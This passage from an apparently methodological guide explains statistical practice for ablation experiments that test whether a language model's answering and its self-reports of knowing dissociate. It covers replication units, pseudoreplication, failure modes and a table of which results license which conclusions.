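If the results of the random ablations do not follow a bell curve, the researcher can instead count how many of the 200 reach 0.21. If none do, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. But if A was the best of 300 candidates in the search, the fair comparison is with the best of 300 random ablations, even when both are tested on new questions.

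### Questions, seeds, training runs and models

Every interval so far describes one model. The unit of replication is what a researcher would have to sample again to retest the claim, so it depends on the claim's scope.

| Claim about | Unit of replication |
|---|---|
| This model on questions of this kind | Question |
| Models produced by this training method | Training run from a new random seed |
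| Language models in general | Independently developed model |

Sampling several answers to one question with different random seeds measures performance on that question more precisely, but it doesn't increase the number of questions. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 1,000 questions were 100 facts in ten wordings each, and results for the same fact had a correlation of 0.5, they would give only as much precision as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent questions. The equivalence tests would then fail. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

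Counting repeated observations of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes it as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Standard methods for comparing AUROC scores do not prevent it. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that one widely used method treats the trained model as fixed and accounts only for the choice of test cases.

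Suppose the researcher trains five models from different seeds and repeats the search for A in each. The falls in AUROC2 are 0.22, 0.05, 0.18, −0.01 and 0.11. The average is 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.23, so the effect of the method on models of this kind remains uncertain. More questions would barely narrow this interval, because question noise explains little of the variation between results. It contributes a standard error of about 0.026 to each result, while the results have a standard deviation of 0.094. With infinitely many questions, the interval's half-width would shrink only from 0.116 to about 0.11.

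*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this principle by treating a training run from one seed as its unit and checkpoints from that run as repeated measurements. For comparisons between models, *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. A single model can still show that a double dissociation is possible, just as one patient was enough to challenge a theory of memory, but it can't show how common the pattern is.

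### Four ways the experiment could fail

**General damage.** If accuracy under A were 0.56 instead of 0.79, A would harm both scores and its accuracy would no longer differ reliably from B's, so the crossing would disappear. The model's low AUROC2 of 0.58 under A would not be evidence of poor self-monitoring, because an ideal observer with normally distributed evidence would score only about 0.55 at that accuracy. The experiment would then show only a single dissociation, from B.

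Suppose the observer's AUROC2 for the unchanged model were 0.80 instead of 0.70, equal to the model's own. The model's own scores would still cross, but the model would have no advantage in judging its own answers, so A would have no advantage to remove. The experiment would then separate answering questions from judging answers, and an outsider can have both skills.

**A shift in willingness to report.** Suppose instead that AUROC2 under A is 0.80, not 0.58, but A makes the model reluctant to claim knowledge. The unchanged model says "I know this" with 90% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, and under A these shares fall to 41% and 8%. AUROC2 has not changed, so A has altered only how much confidence the model needs before it claims to know. But the proportion of answers where the presence or absence of a claim matches the result falls from 81% to 52%, which could be mistaken for severe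 damage to self-knowledge.

Questions that are too easy can hide a loss of task competence. If accuracy were 0.999 before A and 0.990 after it, the fall would easily pass the equivalence test, even though the model's sensitivity, d′, would have dropped by a quarter, from 6.2 to 4.7. On the original questions, the same proportional loss would have lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74 and failed the test. The easy questions would also produce only about ten errors, so the standard error of an AUROC2 of 0.80 would be around 0.05. Harder questions would make the loss detectable and produce enough errors to estimate AUROC2 more precisely.

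### From results to conclusions

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| One score falls and the other does not change significantly | One score is impaired. Whether the other is spared remains open. |
| One score falls and the other passes an equivalence test | A single dissociation. The impaired score may only be more fragile. |
| Both scores fall under both interventions, with no crossing | General damage. The two capacities may or may not be separate. |
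| The interaction is large but the scores do not cross | No evidence of more than one factor, since differences in scale can explain it. |
| The scores cross | No single quantity that helps both scores can explain the results. |
| The scores cross, and both fall under a stronger sham | No single quantity can explain the results, even one that helps one score and harms the other. |
| Each intervention impairs one score, and the other passes an equivalence test | A double dissociation between the task and this kind of report in this model. |
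| The same, but an equally skilled observer judges the answers as well as the model does | A double dissociation between answering and judging answers, with no evidence of self-knowledge. |
| The same, and the model beats the observer except under A | A double dissociation between the task and a report that uses inside information. |
| AUROC2 under B is above the limit for its accuracy | B disrupts the choice of answers, and the model keeps knowledge that it does not use. |
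| The effects also exceed those of nearly all random ablations, after allowing for the search | Evidence for partly separate mechanisms in this model, though other explanations remain. |
| The full pattern recurs across training runs | The conclusion extends to models trained in this way. |
| The full pattern recurs in several independently developed models | Evidence that the separation is common among language models. |
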